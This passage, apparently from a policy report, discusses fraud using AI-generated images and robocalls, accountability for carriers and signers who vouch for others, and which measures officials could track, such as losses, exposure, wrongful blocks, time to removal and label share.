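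This is probably the main reason email defences contained spam but not targeted fraud. A spammer has to reach millions of people and so builds up a bad record, while a fraudster who writes to 50 accounts departments may finish before anyone complains. Phone numbers are even easier to replace. Enterprise Security Tech's *Robocalls Dip in February 2026* (2026) describes a loan campaign that made about 70 million calls in a month from more than 50,000 numbers, or roughly 1,400 calls per number.

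When fraud is this profitable, it becomes more important to hold those who vouch for others accountable. A carrier that could lose its network access for giving false grades would check its customers before giving them an A. For images, the equivalent might be an advertising agency that lets others use its account, or a company that signs pictures for its customers. Each has the same conflict of interest as the carrier if it earns money from everyone it approves and loses nothing when one of them commits fraud.

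A platform could meet these conditions much sooner if it required signatures only from advertisers rather than from everyone. There are far fewer advertisers than users, and the platform can hold a deposit or delay a new account's first campaign.

### What an official should measure

Losses are the closest measure of the harm, although many victims never report them. The FBI counted fraud involving AI separately for the first time in 2025 and recorded 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). That is about 4 percent of all reported losses. The figure doesn't single out images, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so it could rise just because more people suspect AI. An official should track losses to fake endorsements, false identities and forged evidence regardless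 of how the fraudster made the picture.

**Exposure** means how often people see scams, and reports are a poor guide to it. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951. APWG notes that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it, so a better filter can reduce the count without criminals sending less. The security company ZeroFox found a 571 percent rise in threats in Meta's advertisements in one quarter, but the starting number was not published.

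A random sample of the advertisements that users see, chosen without warning the platform, would be more reliable. If one advertisement in 200 is a scam, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 50, give or take 14. A sample of that size is enough to detect a fall by half in the share of scams, but not a fall by a tenth.

**Wrongful blocks** need a separate count, because a platform can reduce exposure by removing anything doubtful. Counting successful appeals misses people who give up, so someone should also recheck a random sample of what the platform removed. It also matters who is wrongly blocked. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC it was concerned that its users' calls might get a C attestation and that carriers would then block them or mark them as spam.

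Time to removal shows how quickly a platform acts once someone reports a scam. An average can hide the worst cases, so it should come with the number of people who saw each scam before the platform removed it. If an advertisement gets 1,000 views an hour, removing it after 6 hours instead of 48 prevents 42,000 views.

The share of AI images that carry a label is easier to obtain than any of these and helps check whether companies obey a labelling law, but it is a poor measure of protection from fraud. Suppose a platform shows 1,000 AI images, of which 50 are unlabelled scams, and labels half of the honest ones. The labelled share is 47.5 percent. If the platform then labels every honest image, the share rises to 95 percent, with as many scams as before. Even if the number of scams doubled to 100, the share would still be about 90 percent.

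Unwanted phone calls have also continued as authentication has spread. In July 2026, Americans received almost exactly as many telemarketing and suspected scam calls as in an average month of 2024. The share of calls that arrived signed reached its highest recorded level the following month.
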